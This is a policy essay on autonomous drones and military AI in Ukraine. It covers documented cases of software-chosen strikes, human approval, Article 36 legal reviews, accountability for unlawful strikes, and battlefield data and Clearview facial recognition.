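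American policy already makes this distinction. The Cipher Brief notes that Pentagon Directive 3000.09 lets operator-supervised weapons select and engage targets for time-critical defence, especially of fixed installations and of vehicles or ships under mass attack. Ukraine needs such weapons more than most states do, since interceptor drones account for nearly 30 percent of the aerial targets it destroys, according to UNITED24 Media.

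The exception still has risks. An interceptor could mistake a Ukrainian helicopter for a Shahed, repeating the Tornado case, and debris from a successful intercept can fall on a street. A gun turret that shoots down FPV drones could also shoot people, and if only its list of permitted targets prevents this, a software update can quickly remove that restriction.

### Three cases without a chosen target

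The official position is most in doubt for attacks on the ground. Public reports describe three cases in which software may have chosen the target, and the quality of the evidence varies widely.

The earliest such strike took place in 2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in the Donetsk region. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described it to *New Scientist* at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware reports that ten quadcopters flew to the front in what he called "Terminator mode", with no video feed and no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. By his account, piloted drones later flew over and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

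UNITED24 Media notes that Kokhanovskyy's account is the only evidence that this happened. Kyiv has not confirmed it. He sells drones and technology and may gain from a story about how deadly they are, but he told it at his own government's event, and it contradicts that government's position. Even if the flight took place as he says, nobody watched the attacks. The piloted drones found bodies and a truck, but artillery, mines and other drones also kill people on that front. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon without a data link may leave no video or operator log, which makes it hard to establish afterwards whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible.

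The result was also modest for weapons meant to kill everything they detected. Ten drones hit about two soldiers and one truck, and nobody has said what the rest hit. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. One academic inferred that the test showed drones work better with people in control. That is a guess, but an overwhelming success would probably have led to a second trial.

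Fedorov also said that Ukraine was already testing AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT*, a summary of The New York Times's reporting in August. Nobody has reported any deaths from attacks in these tests. In an interview that the newspaper published on 31 July 2026, about two weeks after his dismissal, Fedorov predicted that the next stage would be systems capable of attacking targets independently, followed by "battles between autonomous drones controlled by artificial intelligence", as NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports.

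Fedorov was minister until July, so he was in a position to know. He is an enthusiast for the technology, but he had little reason to invent tests that seem to conflict with his former ministry's rule. Meduza's one-sentence paraphrase gives no weapon, date or type of target. A drone that searches for radars would do roughly what Israel's Harpy has done for decades, while one that searches for soldiers would be a much bigger step. If he is right, either the rule has exceptions, the ministry doesn't count tests as use, or the tests break the rule.

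The best-documented case is Russian. On 6 July 2026 a group of about six Molniyas, small winged attack drones, flew at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. One failed to get around a building near the station and crashed. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider. Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where its software was to find an object such as a propane tank and steer into it.

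The investigators base this on several findings, which Meduza lists. The Molniyas they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. This is strong evidence that nobody was flying them, but a drone heading for fixed coordinates doesn't need a pilot either. The investigators also found Nvidia minicomputers, which a drone could use for navigation alone, and these contained pictures of the terrain that could help it stay on course. The most telling evidence is the unencrypted code, which the investigators say showed the kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

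It is less clear which drone the code came from. Meduza writes that it was in the one that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) ("Russia is testing fully AI-controlled attack drones, Ukraine believes") says that the investigators analysed chips from drones that had hit the ground without exploding. Reporters photographed the modules inside two such drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, which is easy to buy through resellers. But The New York Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so the conclusion about that drone may depend on the assumption that it was like the others. The assumption is reasonable, since Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones on the city since May, but Ukraine, as a party to the war, has an interest in the finding.

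Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Her wording is rightly careful, because the drone crashed short of the petrol station, possibly before its software had selected anything. People were in danger because someone had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. A rule requiring a pilot to approve the particular tank at the station would not have saved anyone from a pilot with the same orders.

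The three cases show that "a human decides each strike" can't be taken to describe everything Ukraine does, though they don't show that either army routinely lets software choose whom to kill. Tom's Hardware reports that other officials at the embassy event indicated the government was already discussing with defence companies how to loosen the rule. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a gradual Russian move towards autonomous decisions at the front, which fits the findings in Zaporizhzhia.

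### Whether approval is an illusion

Andrew Hoskins, professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument". He thinks operators almost always face pressure to defer to the software because of its speed and authority. In his view, everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the software and is right, but nothing changes when an operator disagrees and later proves right.

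Ukrainian crews' incentives strengthen his point. A crew that lets a doubtful target go earns no points and can't prove that it was right, because there is no strike to film. If the target was in fact a howitzer, the crew may hear it firing at Ukrainian infantry the next morning. The Patriot crews had similar reasons to believe what their screens showed, and their trust contributed to the deaths of three airmen.

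But people do sometimes overrule or reject software. The pilots in Watling's interviews refused to use "pixel lock" as long as they had video. An interviewee who had talked to several branches of the Ukrainian forces told GZERO Media that units would not let drones with target recognition attack on their own, because the software still made far too many mistakes. Keeping people involved for that reason makes sense only if they catch some of the mistakes. Even the inattentive reviewers in the last row of the table above stop one error in five, whereas the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut had no reviewer.

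Human approval does harm when an army accepts worse software because it relies on the reviewer. Suppose a ministry would demand an error rate of 1 percent from a weapon that attacks alone, but tolerates 5 percent if a person confirms each target. If tired reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, 4 percent get through, four times as many as with the better software and no reviewer. Hoskins's criticism is right in that situation. The remedy is to hold the software to the same standard either way and treat human approval as an additional check.

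Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the fair comparison is with the weapons armies already use. An artillery shell lands roughly where the crew aimed, even if the soldiers there have left and a family has arrived while it was in the air. A drone with a camera can check that an armoured vehicle is still below and fly on if there isn't one. It also carries a much smaller charge. A drone that chooses its own target could therefore harm fewer civilians than an artillery barrage that a human ordered.

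This argument is convincing where the drone replaces an artillery barrage, for example against a trench line that civilians left long ago. It is much less convincing on a supply road 100 kilometres behind the front, which no gun could have reached and where the alternative to the drone may be no attack at all. The errors also differ, because shells scatter more or less at random, but if software mistakes a certain model of tractor for an armoured vehicle, every drone with that software will make the same mistake until someone notices. A drone with a working link and an attentive pilot has the same camera and the same small charge, so the argument supports using weapons with cameras more than it supports removing the person.

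### Limits on area, time and target

A person who doesn't choose the individual target can still limit the attack in other ways, and even in the three cases people made some choices of this kind. Kokhanovskyy, for example, spoke of killing everything "in this particular area".

| System | What a person chooses | Last chance to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted FPV drone | The target, on live video | Just before impact, if the link holds |
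| FPV drone with last-mile guidance | The target, at lock-on | When the link fails |
| Interceptor tested near Kharkiv | The aerial target, on a display | At least until the command to attack |
| Patriot in automatic mode | When to switch it on and make launchers ready | While the interceptor is in flight |
| Ten quadcopters, 2024 | The area and the time of launch | Launch |
| Molniya, 2026, as investigators describe it | The site and the kinds of object | Launch |

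Limits on area and time can do more than better software. Imagine a drone that searches 20 square kilometres for half an hour. Each square kilometre contains an average of 0.1 civilian vehicles at the start, and 0.2 more enter it every hour. The drone comes across

20 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 4 civilian vehicles.

If a drone's software wrongly attacks 5 percent of the civilian vehicles it sees, a flight that doesn't meet a military target first has nearly a one in five chance of ending in a false engagement. Cutting the error rate to 1 percent lowers that chance to about 4 percent. Keeping the 5 percent error rate but restricting the drone to two square kilometres and six minutes lowers the chance to about 1 percent, because the drone then meets an average of only 0.24 civilian vehicles.

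A drone with so little room and time to search will also rarely find an enemy unless scouts have just seen one there. This is partly intended, because it means the commander has to know something about the place before sending the weapon. A human look at the area then partly replaces a human look at the target. It has to be recent, since a road that was empty at noon may be full of evacuees by three.

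An area limit also depends on accurate navigation, which is difficult under jamming. A square of two square kilometres is about 1.4 kilometres wide, so a drone that has drifted 500 metres to one side does more than a third of its searching outside it. Terrain images like those in the Molniyas can correct the drift. Time limits are more reliable because a clock works without satellites. When the time is up, the drone can disarm itself or crash in a field.

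A limit on target types works best for distinctive military targets, such as tanks, radars or Shaheds. It works badly for lorries and worse for people. It also protects civilians only if the targets on the list are well chosen. The Molniyas' software reportedly searched for propane tanks, presumably because they were on its list.

One advantage of the list over a pilot's judgement in the last seconds of a flight is that someone else can examine it beforehand. The Ukrainian investigators could read what the Russian software was meant to attack because its makers had left the code unencrypted. A ministry that buys such software can instead demand the list and the training data from the maker, have someone outside the company approve both, and bar units from loading any unapproved version.

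## Legal review and outside oversight in wartime

A ministry that inspects a drone's target list is checking a product it wants to buy. It may have good reasons for wanting the drone, but they also give it an incentive to approve doubtful software. So it matters who else can examine a weapon and refuse it.

### Reviewing weapons that change every week

Every state party to Additional Protocol I that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine, before fielding it, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances" (International Committee of the Red Cross [ICRC], *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*). Article 36 has no exception for wartime. The protocol has been in force for Ukraine since 25 July 1990, according to the official Ukrainian text, *Додатковий протокол до Женевських конвенцій від 12 серпня 1949 року* (1977).

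It leaves nearly everything else to the state, including who does the review, how long it takes and whether outsiders may read the result. A review often results in a set of conditions on the weapon's use. For example, software that attacks anything shaped like an armoured vehicle may be lawful over an abandoned trench line but unlawful over a town where it could hit tractors.

Unlike an artillery shell, guidance software may change within a week of passing its legal review. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews also covers weapons that a state modifies after approving them, but reviewing every software update would be unworkable. If the makers of Ukraine's 70 or so AI guidance systems each issued one update a week, the state would have 3,640 to review each year. A panel that spent two days on each could review about 125 a year, so the state would need about 29 panels. If only one update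 in 20 needed a full review, two panels would be enough.

A sensible trigger depends on what the update changes:

| Change to the software | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Steadier flight or a clearer display | The maker's own test |
| Retrained recognition of the same targets | A replay of fixed test scenes, with a legal review if errors exceed the approved limit |
| A new type of target, such as people | A new legal review |
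| A larger search area or a longer search | A new legal review |
| Attacks without a person's approval of the target | A new legal review |

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the lawyers approve a module that wrongly attacks 2 percent of the civilian vehicles in its test scenes, and the ministry then accepts any update that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the previous version's rate. After 20 updates, the rate could reach 6 percent without a new review. In a test of 1,000 scenes, each update would add about two errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testers should therefore compare every update with the version the lawyers approved, because a rise from 20 errors to 60 would be easy to detect.

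### Ukraine's reviews

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described its legal reviews as ad hoc in its 2024 report on humanitarian law. The ministry's Legal Department ran the reviews and that year examined three anti-infantry explosive devices, the PVP-50, PVP-100 and PVP-200. It concluded that the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, did not cover the devices as long as soldiers detonated them remotely and nobody could fit a victim-triggered detonator. Another treaty's rules on mines still applied to them.

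The reasoning is careful, but software could quickly make it obsolete. The convention bans devices designed to be set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact. If someone connected the remote trigger to a camera and a program that recognises people, the same explosive would become a banned mine.

The ministry was also preparing a permanent system, with a commission made up of a lawyer, a doctor and a weapons specialist. The commission would check a weapon first against specific treaty bans, then against limits on particular types of weapon, and then against general principles such as distinction. It could bar the forces from adopting a weapon, or attach conditions.

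The ministry expected to adopt the system before the end of 2024, but later documents give little sign that it did. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a set of guidelines for Ukrainian forces, only recommends an Article 36 review before an autonomous system goes into combat. The five documents that the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine requires for codification do not include a legal opinion, though officials may still carry out reviews separately.

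A legal review tied to codification could also come after a weapon's first strikes. Asters, a Ukrainian law firm, describes a procedure from April 2026 that lets the state buy innovative products for experimental use in combat before codification. Article 36 applies as early as the study of a weapon, so the label "experimental" doesn't postpone the duty to review it.

The Legal Department is not an outsider either, since it also drafts proposals for the ministry's leadership and organises legal work across the ministry. Even honest, competent lawyers there may find it hard to block a weapon that their minister has just praised in public. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* describes another check, by legal experts and ethicists who assess projects for Brave1, but cites no procedure for these assessments and no project that was refused. Brave1 also lacks independence, because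 its job is to promote new weapons.

### What Ukraine has put in writing

The available documents are more consistent with UNITED24 Media's statement that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons than with the reported ban on full autonomy. Both could be true if the ban is an internal rule.

The main binding text is the ministry's Order 164 of 2017, an instruction on humanitarian law for the armed forces. Its definition of a military objective applies to drone attacks as well as rifle fire. In 2024 the ministry was preparing a new version with a section on cyberattacks. On AI, the ministry reported that discussions were continuing and referred to a 2020 government plan that called for more AI in weapons and command systems. A military doctrine of January 2024 defines unmanned systems as able to work autonomously, remotely or to a preset plan, but this definition doesn't limit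 what units may do.

The Geneva Call guidelines go much further. Swissinfo's *How Ukraine's army is learning to protect civilians* describes Geneva Call as a Geneva-based organisation that trains Ukrainian soldiers in humanitarian law. The organisation wants "meaningful human control" over both the choice of target and the moment of attack, and recommends autonomous systems only where the level of civilian presence is known and a person can intervene. If the link to the operator fails, the system should return, shut down or make itself harmless. A unit that followed this advice would have little use for an autonomous attack drone, since these drones are most valuable when jamming has cut the link.

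But units don't have to follow the booklet. Geneva Call's *Resources* page lists it as training material, and the booklet itself warns that the armed forces lack clear regulations on these systems. Its checklist forbids a launch until the crew has confirmed every point "or a superior commander's authorisation is obtained". That exception is very wide, because the officer who wants the strike could be the one who waives the checks.

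Ukraine has also made promises abroad. *Ukraine's submission in connection with resolution 79/239*, a statement to the UN on military AI, warned that hasty use of AI with poor target recognition could increase civilian casualties. Ukraine has endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and which is not legally binding. Danylo Tsvok of the ministry's AI centre told AP that the aim was "not about reaching 100% autonomy", and according to Euromaidan Press he has also stressed that a human makes the final decision. A successor could abandon that position without changing any regulations.

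More detailed rules may take a while. The draft *Operational Plan of measures for implementation in 2026–2028* from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation schedules a special defence AI fund for December 2026 and a working group on the ethics and law of defence AI for December 2027.

The ministry can write rules faster than that. In July 2023 it issued an order on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Although Ukraine is not a party to the treaty that bans them, the order requires troops to use them only away from populated areas, record each use and mark the location on a map. A similar order for autonomous weapons could limit where units use them, require a record of each launch and name the official who may approve them. Inspectors or courts would then have specific rules to enforce.

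### The American waiver

The United States has a written procedure for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon's January 2023 version requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, first with the head of research and later with the head of acquisition. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings differ substantially from those approved.

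The reviewers all work for the Pentagon, so they are independent only of the weapon's own programme. The programme's managers must still persuade people who did not design the weapon and will not lose their jobs if it fails.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for urgent military need, but not the separate legal review. This is sensible, because a state may have to accept more uncertainty in an emergency about how well a weapon works, but the emergency doesn't make an unlawful weapon lawful. Congress has also required yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including waivers, so it can notice if waivers become routine.

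Lawyers in Washington are also under pressure to speed up. In July 2025 the Pentagon ordered faster drone purchases, and *Unleashing Drone Dominance*, an article on Articles of War, a blog about the law of armed conflict, argued that legal reviews had to change to keep pace. The danger is that people will cut the review short because it is the easiest step to shorten.

A waiver like the American one would be riskier in Ukraine, where the need has been urgent every day since February 2022. If a minister had signed an open-ended waiver on the first day of the invasion, it could still be in force. A waiver that expired after 90 days would have needed 19 renewals by early December 2026, each requiring someone to explain why the ordinary review was still impossible.

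Ukraine already handles martial law in much this way. Parliament has to renew it, usually for 90 days at a time, and has done so every time, which shows that an expiry date alone can become a formality. Each renewal of a weapons waiver should therefore depend on new evidence. The first waiver could cover a limited number of drones and one type of target. The official who signed it would record the known faults, the missing tests and the reason for the hurry. The waiver would lapse unless the ministry ran those tests and examined a sample of strikes within the 90 days.

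### Where civilian AI law stops

The EU's AI Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes national defence. A company that makes face-matching software would therefore have strict duties under the Act if police used it at a railway station, but none if an army used it only to choose targets. The EU justifies its exclusion by saying that international law is the better framework for military AI. Under that framework, review falls again to the ministry's lawyers under Article 36.

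Ukraine's civilian rules leave the same gap. The country has no dedicated AI statute, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Ukraine*. The Cairo Review notes that Ukraine's AI roadmap of October 2023 follows the EU's approach and does not regulate military use. Ukraine also uses HUDERIA, a Council of Europe method for assessing an AI system's possible effects on human rights. The Council did not design the method for weapons, and the draft plan for 2026–2028 makes these assessments voluntary. A future Ukrainian law that copied the EU's AI Act would presumably copy its military exclusion.

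### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Suppose a crew sends an autonomous drone to search a road for armoured vehicles, and it destroys an ambulance.

The crew members are criminally responsible if they meant to hit protected people or knew that they would. The main provision is Article 438 of Ukraine's Criminal Code, which refers directly to the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. If the crew had checked the road, stayed within its orders and believed that the software worked, a court would probably find that it had made a terrible mistake but had not committed a crime.

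A crew's commander may be responsible for an unlawful order, or for failing to act on violations that he knew or should have known about. The case against him would be much stronger if earlier crews had reported that the software confused ambulances with armoured vehicles. This gives a cautious commander a perverse incentive not to collect such reports. The words "should have known" are meant to prevent commanders from avoiding liability this way, but a prosecutor would still have to show what the missing reports would have contained. Geneva Call recommends logging every mission, including the legal reasons for engaging the target, and protecting soldiers who report violations.

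The manufacturer is harder to hold legally accountable. The March 2026 reform makes it fully responsible for quality, which might support a claim by the ministry over a faulty product. A criminal case would need much more, such as proof that the manufacturer knew about the fault and hid it.

The state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even if nobody can identify a guilty individual. If a strike broke humanitarian law, Ukraine may owe compensation. If its forces took every reasonable precaution and the software still failed, there may have been no violation, and the victims may be legally entitled to nothing. An army could still help some of them by paying for civilian harm without admitting fault.

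The International Criminal Court is meant to try individuals for the gravest international crimes when national courts do not. Ukraine became a member on 1 January 2025, but it used a declaration under Article 124 of the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, to refuse jurisdiction for seven years over alleged war crimes by Ukrainian nationals. Only France and Colombia had used the article before. The Government of Ukraine's *Information of Ukraine*, a report to the UN, presents membership as a way to hold war criminals to account for crimes in Russia's war of aggression.

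The declaration may protect Ukrainian soldiers less than it appears to. In 2014 and 2015, before it joined, Ukraine accepted the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory, the second time with no end date. Lawyers disagree about whether the later declaration can limit that consent. The declaration also does not affect Ukrainian courts. The international court acts only where a state is unwilling or unable to prosecute properly, so Ukraine could have given soldiers much of the reassurance that the declaration's supporters said they needed by investigating its own cases well. The exemption makes the quality of those investigations more important, because until the end of 2031 there may be no international court able to take up cases that Ukraine handles badly.

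### What outsiders can see

Parliament has the most formal power. It approves the defence minister and the budget, and its committees can question officials behind closed doors. But voters can't replace its members while martial law is in force, because Ukrainian law forbids elections during that time. Members also can't assess an error rate that nobody has measured. A closed committee could receive the number of waivers, refusals and suspected false engagements every three months without being told about plans for the next attack.

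The defence ministry also has an inspector general. In March 2026 Fedorov appointed Yurii Myronenko to the post to assess the state of the army and the effectiveness of defence decisions, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Defense Minister Fedorov announces appointments for new deputy, inspector general* (2026). As deputy minister, Myronenko had overseen the development of DELTA and introduced Mission Control. That experience would help him find faults, but he would be judging systems he had helped to build. His published task also concerns effectiveness rather than lawfulness, so his assessments could miss cases in which an effective drone hits the wrong people.

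Watchdogs learn more about spending and appointments than about strikes. NAKO, a Ukrainian organisation that monitors corruption in defence, reported on the earlier change of leadership in *Defence Minister Fedorov Replaces Half of His Deputy Team* (2026). Five deputy ministers left in January, while Myronenko stayed. Such reporting helps outsiders work out who is responsible for a programme, but not how often a guidance module follows the wrong car.

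Journalists need accreditation to work in the combat zone, and the army can reasonably keep them from revealing positions, but they have still found out a good deal. The 2024 flight near Bakhmut became public because a drone maker described it to a reporter; no official body had disclosed it. Press oversight is unreliable because it depends on someone wanting to talk.

The UN's human rights monitoring mission, in Ukraine since 2014, is the most independent of these observers. It investigates both sides and publishes its findings, after showing drafts to the government. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence helps the mission reach areas near the fighting. The ministry says the mission has recorded far fewer violations in the capture of prisoners since the start of the full-scale invasion, and attributes this to better training and stricter compliance. Outside scrutiny is possible during this war,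 and an army can improve under it.

Drone strikes are harder to investigate than the treatment of prisoners, who can describe afterwards what happened to them. Russia does not let the mission into occupied territory, where many of Ukraine's mid-range drones strike. After a false engagement there, the only evidence may be the drone's own data and Russian claims, which few people would accept without other evidence. The ministry could let a few security-cleared inspectors from outside the drone programme compare its flight records with the mission's reports of civilian harm. The inspectors could publish their conclusions and withhold the footage.

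Articles of War's *Ukraine's New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL* (2025) gives officials a reason to accept outside review. In it, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov of the ministry's Legal Department present the 2024 report partly as an answer to Russian disinformation about Ukrainian violations. Such an answer is more convincing when someone outside the ministry has checked it.

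### Does survival permit lower standards?

Andrew Hoskins, who dismissed the idea of a human in the loop, also told UNITED24 Media that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". That prediction is often right, but whether the threat makes those means permissible is a separate question.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer made the best-known argument that a political community may sometimes override the rights of innocent people. He limited this to a "supreme emergency", in which the danger is imminent, defeat would mean something far worse than an ordinary lost war, such as enslavement or massacre, and there is no other way to prevent it. His example was Britain after the fall of France in 1940, when bombing German cities seemed to be its only means of striking back at Nazi Germany. He thought the justification had ended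 by 1942, when Britain had powerful allies and other ways to fight, although most of the bombing came later. Walzer also held that even a leader who was right to give such an order wronged the people it killed.

Ukraine can make a serious case about the nature of the danger, since Russia denies that Ukrainians are a separate nation and has killed and deported civilians in the areas it occupies. It is harder to argue that the danger is imminent now that Ukraine's army is attacking than it was in March 2022, when Russian columns were approaching Kyiv.

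The argument for weak reviews fails because they aren't necessary. Ukraine gets most of the benefit of AI guidance from drones whose pilots choose the target, and lawyers can work during the ten days that codification already takes. It isn't plausible that Ukraine would be defeated because a reviewer spent two of those days on a target list. If a new Russian weapon did make a delay that dangerous, a short waiver of the review would be enough.

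A defender of lower standards could reply that Walzer's conditions are too strict for this case. He was writing about deliberately killing civilians, while a ministry that skips a review only accepts a higher risk of accidents. Delay also kills people, including civilians whom a new interceptor would have saved. This is a better argument, and humanitarian law already allows for it. Order 164 defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. A brigade under assault can check less than a planner with a week to prepare. But that flexibility excuses only what is truly impossible at the time, not a ministry's failure to set up a review in more than four years.

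The law was also written for wars like this one. Governments adopted the Geneva Conventions in 1949, after a war in which several states nearly ceased to exist. If fear for national survival suspended the rules, they would not apply in the wars where civilians most need them. Russia's leaders also describe their war as a defence against a threat to their country's existence. That claim is false, but they too could invoke an exception for states that believe themselves in danger. Ukraine's defence minister wrote in the foreword to the 2024 report that "law must not vanish at war".

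Ukraine has not always kept to this. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the Ottawa Convention, although under the convention a withdrawal cannot take effect while the state is at war. Its military reasons were understandable, because Russia had never joined and was using mines on a huge scale. But a rule gives civilians little protection if a state drops it when following it becomes a military disadvantage, and states could abandon limits on autonomous weapons for the same reason.

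Ukraine is entitled to defend itself, but a just cause does not reduce what an army owes to civilians. Additional Protocol I applies equally to both sides, whatever the causes of the war. Some philosophers, notably Jeff McMahan, argue that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause lose moral protections that their opponents keep, but a person driving to work has done nothing to lose protection, whichever army controls the road. On the supply roads of occupied Ukraine, that driver is also quite likely to be a Ukrainian citizen whom Ukraine's army is fighting to free.

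## Surveillance and battlefield data

A Ukrainian reconnaissance drone looking for military lorries may also film civilian cars and their drivers, and a company may later use the footage to train recognition software. Besides drone video, the state collects sound recordings, intercepted messages, street-camera images and entries in official registers. It uses this data to map enemy positions, identify individuals and train software for weapons. Much of this helps Ukraine defend itself, but the data can easily be reused for other purposes and can outlast the war.

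### DELTA and who sees what

Most battlefield data ends up in the DELTA system. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and the defence ministry took it over in 2023, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* In August 2025, then defence minister Denys Shmyhal ordered every level of the forces to use it as the "unified source for data exchange", according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*.

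When a drone crew spots a howitzer under a net, it adds a point to the map with a picture, a classification and details of the source. An artillery officer can open the point and contact the person who reported it. Other points come from satellites, fixed cameras, ground sensors and scouts. CSIS also lists Zvook, a Ukrainian system that detects targets by sound, and the message-reading tool Griselda. Avengers adds objects it recognises in video. Soldiers were entering more than 600,000 enemy objects a month when CSIS studied the system.

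Access to data in DELTA depends on a user's level of command, so a platoon commander's stolen phone should expose less than a general's. The owner of a live video stream also decides who may watch it. These limits matter because a single login opens many modules. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that this convenience led one of DELTA's managers to call it "Google for military". The ministry can remotely wipe a lost device if its owner has installed the security software, which was voluntary at the time of CSIS's study.

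The users include the border guard and the National Police as well as the army. The police have an assault brigade at the front, so they have good reason to see the map. But police officers also investigate ordinary crimes, and video of a village near the front could help with those investigations. The tiers separate users by rank and unit, and a rule limiting what the data may be used for would have to distinguish an officer's combat duties from his detective work.

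DELTA never deletes data, according to CSIS. That helps analysts follow Russian movements over months, and it could help an investigator establish what a crew saw before it hit the wrong car. But the system also keeps pictures of people's homes and vehicles long after they have lost any military value. The servers are abroad, out of reach of most Russian missiles, but the host country's courts and officials might also be able to demand the data.

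### Combat footage as an asset

Raw video becomes training data once someone labels what it shows, such as a tank, a tractor or a decoy. Ukrainian engineers have trained AI on more than two million hours of drone footage, according to the Cairo Review. Few other countries have such footage to label. The protected collection that Ukraine is opening to British companies has some five million frames, which is tiny by comparison, since two million hours contain 7.2 billion frames even at one frame per second. But selected and labelled frames are worth far more than raw ones. At 30 seconds each, labelling five million would take almost 42,000 hours, or more than 20 years of one person's full-time work.

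Ukraine offers its allies software and data on different terms. In November 2026 Germany signed a letter of intent to become the first foreign country to use DELTA, and it may adapt the system and help develop new features. Germany will receive no combat or other operational data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026). The two governments still have to agree on the practical and legal terms. Allison (2026) reports in *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system* that other countries are on a waiting list and that the developers plan to share the source code and regular updates with partners. Serhii Zahriichuk, chief technology officer of the centre that builds DELTA, expects the first foreign users to test it rather than depend on it.

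The military can let companies train models on selected data, such as thermal images of vehicles in winter, inside a protected environment, according to CSIS. The company can take the improved model but not the footage. This is a sensible compromise, though a model can reveal something about its training data. If Russia obtained a copy, it could also test the model on photographs of its howitzers under various camouflage nets and choose a net that prevents detection. An agreement therefore has to cover the trained model too, including who may receive it and whether the company may sell it in a product for another war. Sending the model abroad may also require an export permit.

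The protected environment covers only data the ministry supplies. CSIS found that firms also collect footage through their own battlefield operations and from social media, where the ministry's controls don't apply.

People in the footage have little protection in any of these cases. Humanitarian law lets an army film enemy soldiers but requires it to protect prisoners from public curiosity. In *Право на приватність* ("The right to privacy", 2026), a study for the Center for Civil Liberties in Kyiv, the lawyer Anna Liudva explains that Ukraine's data protection law normally requires consent to pass personal data to a third party, but makes an exception for national security. She also found no legal mechanism for sharing public bodies' data with AI developers. A civilian who recognises her yard in a training set would struggle to get the footage removed.

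From a drone's usual height, a face covers too few pixels to identify anyone, but a number plate, a house or the last seconds of an FPV drone's flight can reveal much more. The ministry could blur faces and plates before training without making the software noticeably worse at finding howitzers. It shouldn't discard every frame with civilians in it, because software trained without images of family cars is more likely to mistake one for a target.

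### Clearview AI in Ukraine

Clearview AI is an American company that copies photographs of people from the internet and lets officials search them by face. Its software converts a face into a set of numbers, finds the closest matches and links to the pages where those photographs appeared. In March 2022 its then chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, offered Ukraine free access. The database already held more than two billion images from Russian social media, according to Bergengruen's *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*.

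Use grew very quickly:

| | April 2022 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | more than 5,000 | at least 350,000 |
| Agencies | 5 | 18 |
| Users | more than 200 accounts | more than 1,500 officials |

The earlier figures come from IAPP's *Facial recognition use amid Russian invasion of Ukraine raises privacy concerns* (2022), the later ones from Bergengruen.

The first task was to identify dead Russian soldiers. The Geneva Conventions require the parties to a war to record any information that might identify the enemy's dead and to pass it on through official bureaus, so identifying them served a recognised duty. Ukraine's use of the results is more debatable. The interior ministry put names on a public website, which listed more than 71,000 people by November 2023, and officials also contacted families directly. The Ministry of Digital Transformation told The Record, for *At war with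 facial recognition*, that it wanted relatives to know they could collect the bodies, and that it also wanted to give Russians a sense of the war's true toll. The second aim relies on grief to persuade, and if a match were wrong, a living man's parents would be told that their son was dead.

Other uses had clearer benefits. Prosecutors for Crimea used the software to identify 198 Ukrainian children whom Russia had taken, the people who had adopted them, and more than 70 members of a pro-Russian militia. Officials also used it to look for infiltrators at checkpoints and to help citizens who had lost their papers. By late 2023, within 20 months of Ukraine starting to use the software to identify dead invaders, the State Bureau of Investigation was also using it for ordinary policing, such as identifying drug dealers. The bureau's head of IT called it "an integral part of our work".

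Ukraine said that Clearview had helped identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. If each identification took one search, about two in three searches succeeded, a surprisingly high share for a collection that included grainy pictures and burned faces. The total is possible, because one photograph can show several soldiers, but no public figure shows how many of the identifications were correct.

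Clearview advertises an accuracy of 99.85 percent. An officer can infer little from that figure about a particular match, because the software searches some 40 billion images. Even if pictures of two different people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, a search would return about 40 pictures of the wrong people. At a checkpoint, false matches can also outnumber correct ones because infiltrators are rare. If 10,000 people pass through, five of them infiltrators, and the system flags all five but also wrongly flags 0.15 percent of the rest, about 15 of the 20 people flagged are innocent.

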